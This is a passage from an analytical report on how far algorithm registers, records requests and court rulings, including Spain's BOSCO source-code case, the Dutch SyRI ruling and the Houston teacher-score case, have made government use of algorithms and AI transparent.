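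Only four of the 43 calls were with citizens, two with journalists and two with people from politics, while eight were with regulators and eight with researchers and other specialists. ICTU found no relevant differences between these groups, but could hardly have detected any with so few people in each. The project team was asking about its own product, and participants visited the site because the team had invited them. The study is a good guide to the faults of the 2023 website, though the team may have fixed many of them since. It does not show who visits the site unprompted. The register has also grown, by its own count, from 109 algorithms at its launch to 1,424 in April 2026.

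At least one watchdog has used the Dutch national register. For the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) used the register and other public documents to examine whether the ten largest Dutch municipalities followed data protection law when they used algorithms (*Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*). Readers like this can use register entries to raise questions that a municipality has to take seriously.

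In the 2022–23 session, Dutch members of parliament asked the government how far the register achieved its aim of greater transparency. In an answer the Tweede Kamer published, the government said that an entry first of all shows that an algorithm exists, and then helps people understand what officials use it for, why and how.

### Ombudsmen and campaigners read one entry

De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch municipal register's entry for Avola, a welfare program. They interviewed four municipal employees, then ran workshops with two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society groups. In the main workshops, six of the eight participants received a large printed map of the system as the register described it. They spent 40 minutes adding what they thought was missing and another 40 discussing it.

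Among the outsiders, the civil society staff asked what type of algorithm Avola was, who had taken part in the impact assessments, and whether those assessments still applied to the current version. The ombudsman's staff were more interested in what happened to the citizen than in how the program worked. One of them thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

The municipality had entered little more than "Yes" for both impact assessments. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment because the municipality cooperated with them. It contained no evidence of rights violations, but also no error rate. In answer to a question about errors, officials had written that the errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. An employee attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise or resources for the assessment.

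Caseworkers might overlook Avola's mistakes, and if the municipality handled each complaint separately, it might never notice that several had the same cause. De Troya and colleagues inferred these scenarios from the maps and documents and did not observe them. No welfare applicants or caseworkers took part. The outsiders had far more time and guidance than a normal reader of the register, and still had difficulty. If an ombudsman's researcher cannot judge a system after several hours with its entry, an applicant is unlikely to manage it alone.

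### Visa applicants and Canada's triage system

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas. The program groups applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether those applicants are admissible, and only officers can refuse an application.

The department published its Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the program, together with a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, because people can follow its rules. The department rated the overall impact as moderate and the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". But it did not publish much of its bias testing and other supporting material, and gave few details about which facts place an applicant in which group. Only nine of the assessment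 form's 65 risk questions call for a longer written answer.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada, collected in September 2025. A program sorted the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the posts in the three topics specifically about temporary resident visas, which made up about 5% of the total.

The applicants were mostly trying to work out what the department wanted. One forum user described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover, declared 1,500 Canadian dollars, and received a refusal citing insufficient funds. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Others wondered whether an American visa would speed up an application, or whether a family should apply together. A pregnant woman had applied for her parents to visit and support her, and feared that another refusal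 would hurt their chances later.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the department's openness did not give applicants a usable understanding of the process. They argue that the official rating also leaves out the harm of waiting, since a delay can lead someone to lose a job or keep parents from attending a birth.

The second point is convincing, but the first needs a qualification. The researchers did not show anyone the impact assessment, and applicants rarely discussed the algorithm and may never have heard of it. Even a perfect assessment of the triage program would not have explained the transit refusal, because an officer made that decision. The applicant needed to know how officers judge whether a traveller has enough money. Applicants who were still waiting had more reason to want the missing details about the program, since its sorting can affect how quickly an application moves.

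Applicants used one piece of official information, the department's published processing times. They compared these with their own waits and corrected each other's expectations. One reported that the estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, while another had received a decision after 270 days. This suggests that people will use official figures that help answer a question they already have, even if they never open an impact assessment.

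The sample is also limited because Reddit users are not representative of visa applicants and the researchers could not recover deleted posts, which may have included some of the most sensitive cases. Their claim that automation mainly speeds up simple applications is plausible given the program's design, but they had no processing data to test it.

### Are registers a box-ticking exercise?

Nieuwenhuizen studied the Dutch registers in *Algorithm Registers: A Box-Ticking Exercise or Meaningful Tool for Transparency?* (*Information Polity*, 2024). According to Peljto and colleagues, she found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs told her the information was of limited use to them.

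But she also found that registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues report that another team found similar effects in six Dutch public organisations. In their own study, Peljto and colleagues checked two German platforms against a list of transparency goals and found large gaps in the information about training data and risks. They did not interview the people who run or use the platforms, so they can't show whether writing the entries changed anything.

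Defenders of registers can argue that citizens do not need to read them as long as experts do. A member of the British team told Arriagada and Garrido that people like to know the information is there, because they trust academics and other experts to raise the alarm if something looks wrong. The argument is reasonable, but the public's confidence is justified only if experts do look, and the team had no visitor data to check whether they did.

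Bagchi's work shows that some experts do consult registers, but the complaints of the Dutch watchdogs and the questions about Avola suggest that current entries seldom give them enough information to judge a system. For now, a register seems most useful to them as a list of systems to ask about. GobLab's representative similarly said that once people know an algorithm exists, they can request documents about it or challenge a decision.

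There is more evidence that registers make officials manage their systems more carefully, though most of it comes from the officials themselves. ACM's staff told NL Digital Government that the national register had prompted them to update and expand their internal list and to ask whether their systems were up to standard. NL Digital Government is a government website that promotes the register, so it is unlikely to quote officials who found the register unhelpful. Still, an auditor could check the internal list.

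Avola is the best available counterexample. The municipality had registered the program, assigned staff to algorithm governance and completed both impact assessments, yet it kept no figures on errors. Officials may have thought harder about Avola because of this paperwork, but an ombudsman would need the error figures most, and the register entry did not indicate that they were missing.

### How to find out

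Researchers could test whether registers improve officials' practice by using the staggered introduction of the British standard, which began with the main departments. If they do, those departments should have started measuring errors, corrected faults and withdrawn poor tools sooner than agencies with similar tools. If registration is only a formality, the departments should have produced more documentation without changing the tools. The researchers would need internal change logs and test results from before and after registration, because in interviews officials would mostly describe their work as they like to see it.

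Even a clear improvement would not show that publication was necessary, because an internal inventory might make officials just as careful. Comparing Australian agencies, whose registers are internal, with similar agencies elsewhere that must publish theirs could help answer this. ACM's experience suggests that publication adds some pressure, but ACM is only one regulator.

The value to intermediaries is easier to measure. Researchers could collect a year's records requests, parliamentary questions, complaints and news stories about public AI systems, and ask the people behind them how they first learned of each system and whether a register entry had shaped their questions. Visitor numbers would be less informative because they count officials looking for ideas, whose visits do nothing for oversight, the same as a reporter whose visit may lead to an inquiry.

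The best way to test whether register entries help citizens would be to have citizens use them. In 2023, the Dutch justice ministry's information service had a panel of citizens browse its two register entries, then discussed with them what they wanted to know and whether they had found it (Justid, 2023). A larger study could recruit people who had recently lost a benefit or been refused a visa, give half of them the relevant entry, and see whether they were better than the rest at spotting a mistake in their case and finding the right place to appeal.

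## What requests for official records have yielded

A reader who finds a gap in a register entry can file a records request for the underlying documents. One answer reveals little about a government as a whole, because it may depend on which official handled the request. Some researchers therefore send the same request to many agencies and count the answers to test how access laws work in practice.

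In a study that was not about AI, Selin and Butcher (2024) compared how 248 American state agencies handled an identical records request. The strictness of a state's law only partly explained what agencies released. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered.

### Two American studies from 2018

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 records requests with public bodies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs, covering pre-trial detention, child welfare, policing and teacher evaluation. They wanted to know whether a member of the public could learn from the documents which policy choices each program contained and how useful and fair it was.

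Almost none of the requests produced enough information to judge the program. Some agencies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman did not consider this the biggest obstacle. Agencies often had no adequate records of what they wanted a program to achieve or how well it worked, and suppliers had not told them enough about how it was built. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the fullest response. It owned its child-welfare screening tool and had a detailed account from the researchers who developed it.

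In *Opening the government's black boxes*, Fink (2018) reviewed American laws, regulations, advisory opinions and court rulings on the disclosure of algorithms, then analysed how agencies had responded to requests for them. She found both policy and practice inconsistent, so two people with much the same request could get different results from different agencies.

### What has changed since then

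In 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier for federal agencies to withhold business information by broadly expanding the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, according to the Media Law Resource Center (2023). Many federal courts had previously required agencies to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Now it can be enough that a company customarily keeps the information private and the government has assured it of confidentiality. A supplier that treats its accuracy tests as confidential therefore has a better chance of keeping federal agencies from releasing them. The ruling does not bind the states, whose own laws governed the requests by Brauneis and Goodman.

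Requesters have also begun to ask about general-purpose tools, and agencies can answer some of these questions briefly. In November 2025 New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) partly granted a request that asked which AI tools it had approved and for the documents about them. It named Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI, and enclosed its AI policy. Anthropic is a company, not a product, so the answer left some doubt about what staff could use.

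Because governments now process and publish many requests online, researchers can study far more answers than Brauneis and Goodman could. *Shadows of Transparency* (2026) uses a large set of Dutch responses to look for signs that agencies are obstructing access. In one case it describes, an agency responded and applied the legal exemptions, but the records it released were meaningless. Ordinary compliance statistics would count this as a success. Similarly, a count of answers about AI could treat the release of 300 pages about a model as a success even if every variable were blacked out.

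### The Cabinet Office's American models

Computer Weekly reported on 5 November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools at the British Cabinet Office relied on models from US companies. The figures came from a records request. The Cabinet Office withheld its continuity plans, which would show how it expects to keep working if it loses access to a model.

An earlier request produced the names of the models behind four tools for British civil servants (Redbox, Consult, Lex and Parlex), according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a Guardian report from June 2025. The newer answer adds a count for a whole department. Without it, a reader would have to compile the count from separate register entries, which may not exist.

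But the count does not show how dependent the Cabinet Office is. A tool that twenty people use to tidy their notes counts as much as one that thousands use every day. Some tools can switch to another company's model in an afternoon, while others would need months of new testing. The continuity plans would probably show both how much each tool matters and how hard it would be to switch. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing whether each tool has a plan and when staff last tested it, though there may be good reasons to withhold technical details.

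### Six ways a request can fail

Sometimes the agency does not have the requested record. A request to the UK Ministry of Defence revealed that it does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The requester got no list of documents, but learned that the ministry has no central way to find the policies affected if a model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake.

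In other cases the supplier holds the information. One of the six programs in Brauneis and Goodman's study, the Public Safety Assessment, estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed it, published the factors and their weights. But the courts that used the score never received the data and analysis behind them, so they could not release that material.

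*Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that agencies deal with this when they buy a system. They could consider bidders' openness as well as their price, and require data-sharing in the contract. This would help only with new contracts, and a small town may lack the bargaining power to insist on it.

Agencies also cite trade secrets and other commercial interests when they withhold records. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and civil liberties campaigner, asked the European Research Executive Agency for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an automated lie detector for border checks. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the commercial interests of the project's members. That reason is more plausible for a method that competitors could copy than for an ethics report, so requesters can often get more by asking for each document separately.

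The National Archives in Britain refused even to name its AI tools, arguing that disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime by weakening its cyber-security. An attacker could use a list of tools to look for known weaknesses. But the New Zealand ministry published its list, and British officials named the models behind Redbox, so the risk is less obvious than the refusal implies. The National Archives did answer other parts of the request, saying it had no AI strategy and no dedicated AI budget.

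American local governments also often refuse records requests on security grounds. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024) examines the law on records about city technologies such as licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. Even in states that define public records broadly, officials regularly rely on exemptions, often those for law enforcement.

Cost is another ground for refusal. A British government department can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which allows 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. In New York, the police argued that searching for records Amnesty International wanted on face recognition and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 would be too burdensome. In 2022, a court ordered them to release 2,700 documents. Such refusals can reward bad filing, because an agency that leaves its contracts and test results in hundreds of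 inboxes is more likely to exceed the limit than one that stores them together.

Finally, an agency may not answer. *Bots at the Gate* (2018), a report by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill on automated decisions in Canadian immigration, drew on a project that had filed 27 access requests with the government. The records had still not arrived when the report was published. Getting no answer is the least informative result, because the requester cannot tell whether the agency has the documents and has no stated reason to challenge. Many laws treat a missed deadline as a refusal so that the requester can appeal.

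Requests for records that fail for different reasons can look alike in a table of results, but they call for different remedies. A judge can reject a weak claim of secrecy and a regulator can enforce a deadline, but neither can do much when the request is for the results of a test that nobody carried out.

### Why the law reaches only existing documents

Most access laws give people a right to documents, not explanations. *The Right to Transparency in Public Governance* (Olsen, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2024) explains why such laws yield little about AI when agencies document their systems poorly. Someone who asks why a model uses a claimant's age may be able to get a memo in which officials discussed the choice. But if officials settled the question in conversation, the law does not normally require them to write down their reasons now.

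In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information in a database counts as an existing document if staff can extract it with the search tools they normally use, but not if extracting it would take a substantial investment.

In the invented fraud-score example, the agency inspected 2,000 claims by single parents and 3,000 by other claimants. If its software can already sort inspections by household type, a requester under the EU rule could obtain those two numbers even if no report contained them. But the most revealing figures were the shares of honest claimants who faced an inspection, 9.2% and 2.8%. To calculate them, the agency has to estimate how much fraud its inspectors missed. It can do that only by checking a random sample of claims, so a requester cannot obtain these figures if the agency never checked one.

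This gives agencies a reason not to test their scores for discrimination, because testing creates a document that critics can request. Requiring agencies to test and keep the results would remove much of that incentive. The campaigner who obtained the names of the models behind Redbox wants the government to keep transparent records of mistakes made by Humphrey, the set of tools that included Redbox. Even if officials did not publish those records, people could request them.

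### Officials' prompts as public records

When an official uses a chatbot, the exchange may leave a written record of work the official used to do in their head or in conversation with a colleague. An outsider can see what the official asked, what the model answered and, by comparing the answer with the final document, what the official kept. This kind of influence on a document is very hard to trace from a register entry for a writing assistant.

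In 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. His department first refused because he had used the chatbot both privately and officially. New Scientist narrowed its request to the official conversations, and the department released them. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant.

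The British department decided this case itself, so the decision is not a binding precedent. But the department accepted that a minister's exchanges with a commercial chatbot could be official information, and that the purpose of a conversation mattered more than which company ran the service. The same law would still let a department withhold some conversations, such as those about a policy that ministers are still developing.

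City governments have released such records in larger quantities. Also in 2025, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State.

Requesters can get only the chats that someone has kept. An agency cannot reliably recreate a deleted answer by entering the same prompt again, because chatbots vary their wording and companies replace their models. To judge how a model influenced a briefing, an outsider would need the prompt, any documents the official attached, the answer, the date and the version of the model. It also helps to know which briefings involved AI, which a requester could hardly find out from the Ministry of Defence.

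Publishing prompts may also change how officials work. Some will check the answers more carefully if a journalist might read them later. Others may move to a private account or stop asking questions that make them look ignorant. Kyle's requests for definitions, for example, would be easy to mock. Discouraging such questions would be a pity, because looking up an unfamiliar word helps a minister do his job better than pretending to know it. British guidance says the law covers official business in private accounts, but a department first has to know that the conversation took place.

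### Rulings that Spanish authorities ignored

A successful appeal does not guarantee that the requester will receive anything. In its management report for 2025, Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish authorities had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, 324 at central government level and 942 at regional and local level. Hundreds of other cases had gone to court.

These rulings cover every kind of information, and few are likely to concern algorithms. The count also does not include the total number of disclosure orders that the transparency bodies issued. If they issued 2,000, then 1,266 breaches would mean that the system barely worked, but if they issued 50,000, the 1,266 would be a much smaller problem. The larger regional and local figure does not prove that those authorities behave worse, because Spain has thousands of municipalities and only a few ministries. Still,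 more than a thousand breaches show that some authorities can ignore an order for years.

Civio also asked 22 ministries who advised them. This request resembles the American field tests, though it did not concern AI. Only four ministries gave a full list, and some of the others cited national security. After more than a year, and with the support of Spain's transparency council, Civio had 530 names but not the rest. In July 2025 it announced that it would go to court.

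Even a court victory may not secure the records. In 2025, Civio won its case over BOSCO, the program that checks eligibility for the electricity discount, but it had not received the source code by the end of that year. Civio blames the lack of consequences for authorities that disobey. Its explanation fits the numbers, but some authorities may just be disorganised, and Civio acknowledges that administrative routine sometimes causes a lack of transparency.

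### Requesters choose their targets

Brauneis and Goodman chose six significant programs they already knew about. The request about the models behind Redbox came from someone who campaigns against AI companies using creative work without paying for it. Civio tends to look for systems that may be harming people. Choosing targets this way is sensible for exposing problems, but it makes it risky to generalize about government from the results.

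The error can be large. Suppose a government has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are controversial. Its agencies refuse 60% of requests about the controversial systems and 10% of requests about the others. If someone asked about every system, the agencies would refuse 125 requests (30 + 95), or 12.5%. A journalist instead asks about 40 controversial systems and 10 others and receives 25 refusals (24 + 1), or 50%. The journalist's figure is accurate for those requests but is four times the rate for the whole government.

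Results from records requests can also make agencies look more open than they are, because people can't ask about systems they have never heard of, and agencies may be most secretive about those. Published accounts are skewed too, because newspapers are more likely to report a surprising disclosure or an outrageous refusal than a dull, complete answer.

Researchers could run a better test by drawing agencies at random from an official list and asking each for the same few documents about its most widely used AI system, such as the contract, the latest accuracy test and the instructions to staff. They would decide in advance what counts as a useful answer, then record every refusal, fee and missed deadline. They could compare agencies that must publish register entries with those that don't have to, to see whether registration makes documents easier to obtain. The test would miss systems that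 agencies conceal, but it would give a much better idea of what an ordinary requester can expect.

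## What courts have ordered governments to disclose

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the source code of BOSCO, the software used for the country's electricity discount. Courts can also rule against a secret system without ordering its disclosure. In 2020 a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a fraud detection system, but the public never saw its model. The legal route a case takes largely determines what the court can order.

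### Three legal routes

Anyone can request records under a public right of access, whether or not the AI system affects them. If the agency refuses, a court decides whether an exemption justifies the refusal and, if not, orders the agency to hand over the documents. The BOSCO case involved a request of this kind.

A person affected by a decision may have a right to reasons, for example under data protection law or a constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The court asks whether she knows enough to understand and challenge the decision. She may receive an explanation of her own case without seeing the code, and other people may learn nothing from the explanation.

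Litigants can also challenge the law that authorises a system. The court then decides whether that law respects higher-ranking rights such as privacy. If it does not, the government may have to stop using the system, but it does not necessarily have to explain how the system worked.

In the invented fraud-score example, a journalist could use the public right to records to request the agency's test results. The single parent could use her right to reasons to learn that the score counted one month's wages twice. A civil rights group could ask a court to set aside the law that lets the agency score claimants. If the group won, inspections based on the score would end for everyone, but the error in the single parent's wage record might remain.

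### What BOSCO does with an application

A household applies for the discount through its electricity company, which enters the applicant's details in BOSCO. The program checks them against government databases and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be fully checked. According to the Tribunal Supremo's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the company has to follow the result. Vulnerable households get 35% off the energy part of the bill, and severely vulnerable ones get 50%.

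BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that an applicant does not meet the requirements. This prevents the company from learning, for instance, that a customer has a disability or is a victim of gender-based violence. The court thought this could be reasonable, but pointed out that applicants have no other way to find out the reasons. They can complain to the consumer services, but without knowing why they were rejected.

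### From the request to the Supreme Court

Civio sent its request for the code and the technical documents to the ministry responsible for energy on 17 September 2018. The ministry did not answer, which counted as a refusal. Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, where the ministry argued that source code was neither "content" nor a "document" and therefore fell outside the transparency law.

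In February 2019 the council rejected the ministry's security claims because the ministry had hardly explained them, but it accepted that copyright protected the code. The ministry had to release the rest. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program should do, and test cases, which give the expected results for typical applicants. Civio then went to court to get the code.

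At that time only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed a complicated procedure, faulty software and poor information about refusals. These figures do not measure how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, because those without the discount include people who never applied.

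A court in Madrid ruled against Civio in December 2021. It reasoned that the two documents showed how the program worked and whether it worked correctly, so it dismissed Civio's claim about errors as unfounded. This reasoning is weak because a specification describes the intended program, and the actual program may differ. Suppose the law grants the discount to households with an income of up to 15,000 euros, but a programmer writes the condition as "less than 15,000". BOSCO would then refuse a household with exactly 15,000 euros. The specification could still be right, and every test case could pass if none used that exact amount. Someone who read the code would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

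The Audiencia Nacional, a national court that heard the appeal, confirmed the refusal in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay costs. It relied on a report by the head of the government unit that ran BOSCO, who warned that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw nobody else knew about, and use it to reach personal data or change records in other government databases. The listed dangers also included mining cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

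The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November 2024. The transparency council, whose 2019 decision Civio was challenging, had since changed its position on access to algorithms and withdrew from the case, leaving the State to defend the refusal alone.

### What Civio and the State argued

Civio argued that the public had an interest in knowing how the government grants or refuses the discount, and in checking for mistakes. It had already found two mistakes. BOSCO refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it, and made large families give a consent that the law did not require. Civio wanted the code so that it could check for more errors.

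Civio also argued that BOSCO itself makes the decision, because no official takes part, and that the code was the rule the government actually applied to each applicant. Spanish copyright does not cover laws, regulations or official decisions, so on this argument it did not cover BOSCO's code either. In case the court disagreed, Civio asked for at least the part of the code that determines the result, so that it could compare it with the law.

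The State replied that a household's entitlement depends on the law, not the code. It argued that the requirements are public, and that an applicant who disputes a refusal has to prove that she meets them, not that the program made a mistake. It described BOSCO as merely a tool that companies use to check eligibility. It also said that copyright protected the whole program, and that releasing it would expose weaknesses and put applicants' personal data at risk.

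The State's argument about entitlement is reasonable for an applicant who knows the rules and is willing to complain, but it does little for a widow who assumes the computer is right. Even if one widow complains successfully, that doesn't help the others if the office handling her complaint never learns that the program refused them all for the same reason.

### How the court weighed the arguments

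The Supreme Court agreed with the State that BOSCO is a computer program, not a regulation or an official decision, and that copyright therefore applies, which Civio had conceded at the hearing. It also agreed that the State could raise exemptions in court that the transparency council had not accepted.

But Spanish law requires exemptions to be justified and proportionate, and copyright alone does not settle whether the public may see the code. The court therefore asked how much harm disclosure would do. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs. That purpose carries less weight when the law requires the government to write a program and the government does not compete in a market. The court found that a mere risk of unauthorised copying did not justify a refusal.

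The court added that the government could reduce this risk with conditions, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality. The final order contains no such conditions. If the government imposed them, Civio might be able to announce that BOSCO refuses widows but not publish the lines of code responsible, so other programmers could not check its finding.

On security, the Supreme Court could not re-examine the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure creates vulnerabilities, but it could decide what followed from that finding. The National Cryptologic Centre, the Spanish agency for the security of government information systems, had written that disclosure makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The judges reasoned that if such a general risk were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public program, and an exemption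 that requires case-by-case weighing would become absolute.

The court also noted that developers can often foresee security risks and design for them, and that outside scrutiny may reveal flaws early enough to fix them. Spain had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data, so the exemption for personal data did not apply.

In favor of disclosure, the Tribunal Supremo weighed the purpose of the discount, which is to protect poor households, and the way BOSCO works. Spain's data protection authority had concluded in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated individual decisions and is not just a tool for looking up information. The program gives no reasons for its refusals, and any error affects everyone in the same situation, which the court called a "multiplier effect". There was also no independent authority to make sure that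 such programs worked properly. The court used the State's own description of BOSCO as merely auxiliary to reason that any security risk would be confined to one narrow operation.

The judges concluded that Civio needed the code, because a functional description would not let it check in detail whether BOSCO follows the law. They did not decide whether BOSCO had errors, though they accepted Civio's interest in finding out.

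### How far the ruling reaches

The general rule in the judgment is that people must get the information they need to understand how an automated system works, which may sometimes require access to its source code. The duty to weigh the interests and explain why an exemption should prevail applies to every request. Civio wrote that the ruling "now applies to any, any algorithm or programme" that public bodies use and that affects citizens, which is too broad if it means a right to the code of all such programs.

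*El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) places the ruling in the context of social rights and vulnerability, which mattered to the judges. They might not rule the same way on a program that schedules road repairs, for example.

A commercial fraud score would also be a harder case than BOSCO. The supplier could argue that competitors would copy its product, which is the kind of harm copyright is meant to prevent. If an inspector made the final decision, the agency could argue that the score doesn't decide anything. It could also cite the exemption for investigating offences, which the State did not use in the BOSCO case. The court would still have to examine whether these arguments apply to the information requested. They would be much weaker against disclosing the score's error rates than against disclosing its variables.

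The judges' reasoning about source code depends partly on BOSCO being rule-based. They described an algorithm as a chain of preset instructions, and BOSCO's code as a translation of the legal requirements into a programming language. An outsider can compare that code with the law.

Outsiders cannot judge a trained model just by checking its code against the law. The code behind the French benefits agency CNAF's score may calculate the odds of an overpayment correctly, but no law says how much each fact about a household should count. To judge the weights the agency uses, an outsider needs to know how it arrived at them, how often the score is wrong and for whom. A court order to release only the code would leave out most of this information.

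Even so, much of the judgment applies well to trained models. The judges wanted to protect people against arbitrary decisions and discriminatory bias, and referred to decisions that are "totally or partially" automated. They also had no doubt that software is public information whatever its format, so it would be hard to argue that a file of model parameters is not. A requester relying on the ruling should therefore ask for the parameters, the test results and a description of the training data as well as the code.

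As one of its reasons, the court stressed that no independent authority supervised such programs. That reason may weaken once the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to high-risk systems, because an agency could then claim that outsiders no longer need to check those systems themselves. That argument would not apply to rule-based programs like BOSCO, which fall outside the Act.

A dispute in Galicia, a region in north-western Spain, is already testing how far the ruling extends. The regional government uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers, and Civio wants the model. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), the government and the regional transparency commission both oppose this. Civio has appealed to Galicia's high court, where the government and the commission argue that publication would cost the government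 its "return on investment". They also cite security problems without specifying them.

The security argument looks much like the one that failed in the BOSCO case. The investment argument may be stronger than the State's was in that case if Galicia can show that it planned to sell or license the system, because the Supreme Court assumed that public software is mostly outside the market. Galicia could also argue that a suggested job, unlike the BOSCO discount, is not a legal entitlement. But an unemployed person whom the system keeps overlooking may miss work without receiving a refusal they could appeal, which is a good reason for someone else to examine the model.

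### Waiting for the code

Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025 and made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026, according to its *Management Report 2025*. The page where Civio publishes the case files lists the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but not the code.

The judgment requires the State to provide the code but sets no deadline, whereas the transparency council gave the ministry ten working days in 2019 to provide the other documents. Under Spanish procedural law, a winning party can ask the court to enforce a judgment once two months have passed since the authorities received it. The court can then impose repeated fines of 150 to 1,500 euros on the officials responsible. These fines are probably too small to put pressure on a ministry, but they may matter to an official who has to pay them personally.

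It is also unclear which version of the code Civio should get. In 2018 it asked for the code then in use, but the judgment refers only to the source code of BOSCO and doesn't specify a version. The old version could help explain refusals from that time but may not contain the errors that affect applicants today. The current version would contain any errors that affect applicants now but may not explain the earlier refusals. Ideally, Civio would get both versions and a record of the changes, which would also show whether the ministry corrected the errors involving widows and large families.

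Even then, Civio would need to confirm that the ministry had handed over the program it really uses. Civio could run the code on invented households and compare the results with the live system's, but this would require the ministry's cooperation, and the judgment does not mention such a test.

### Courts that ruled against secret systems

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine data from several public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It did not publish the risk model, the indicators or the data used in particular projects, arguing that publication would let people adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law that authorised the system.

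In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against the law authorising SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance with the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It found the system too hard for outsiders to understand and check. The parties disagreed about how advanced the technology was, and the court could not settle this because the State had not disclosed enough. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

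The court thus rejected a system it could not properly examine, much as Binns and Lazar recommend. The SyRI law lost its binding effect, and the government did not appeal. But the public did not learn which indicators the government had used or whether the system had treated anyone unfairly. People flagged by SyRI were therefore hardly better able to challenge the result than before.

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS withheld its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores itself. The teachers' union sued.

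In May 2017 a federal judge let the union go to trial on its central claim, that teachers could not defend their jobs without a way to verify their scores. Each score depended on data about other teachers, so a teacher with only her own data could not find out whether her score was right. Correcting one score could also change others. The judge rejected other claims, including one that the scores were too irrational a basis for employment decisions.

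The Houston judge did not think the teachers were entitled to SAS's trade secrets. He thought that if a public body makes a fair procedure impossible by basing dismissals on a secret algorithm, the right remedy is to end that policy and leave the secrets alone. The district settled before trial, in October 2017, and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of such scores as long as nobody could independently verify them.

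This remedy protects people well when an agency can do without the system. A school district, for example, can evaluate teachers by watching their lessons. The remedy would be a poor one for BOSCO, because shutting down the program would not by itself give the discount to the widows it had refused, and could delay the discount for everyone else.

### An explanation instead of the code

A mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a private company that calculates credit scores. When she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, it cited trade secrecy.

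The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot just send a complicated formula. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

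The ruling matters for governments because most public bodies are subject to the same data protection rules, although the police have separate ones. Since Spain's data protection authority regards BOSCO's results as automated decisions, a refused applicant has a strong case for such an explanation. If she learned that she would have qualified with 500 euros less income, she could check whether the program had used the right income. But she could not tell from this whether BOSCO also refuses other widows, which is why Civio needed the code.

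These rules may also cover a score even when an official makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score is an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. To avoid the duty to explain, a government agency would therefore have to show that its officials depart from the score in practice. A rule that merely allows them to do so would probably not be enough.

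The Austrian customer's experience also resembles Civio's. In 2019 she won a ruling that the company must give her more information, but the authority in charge of enforcing it refused to act because it thought the company had done enough. The enforcement dispute reached the Court of Justice, which sent it back to a court in Vienna to apply the new principles.

### CoronApp and the value of a late order

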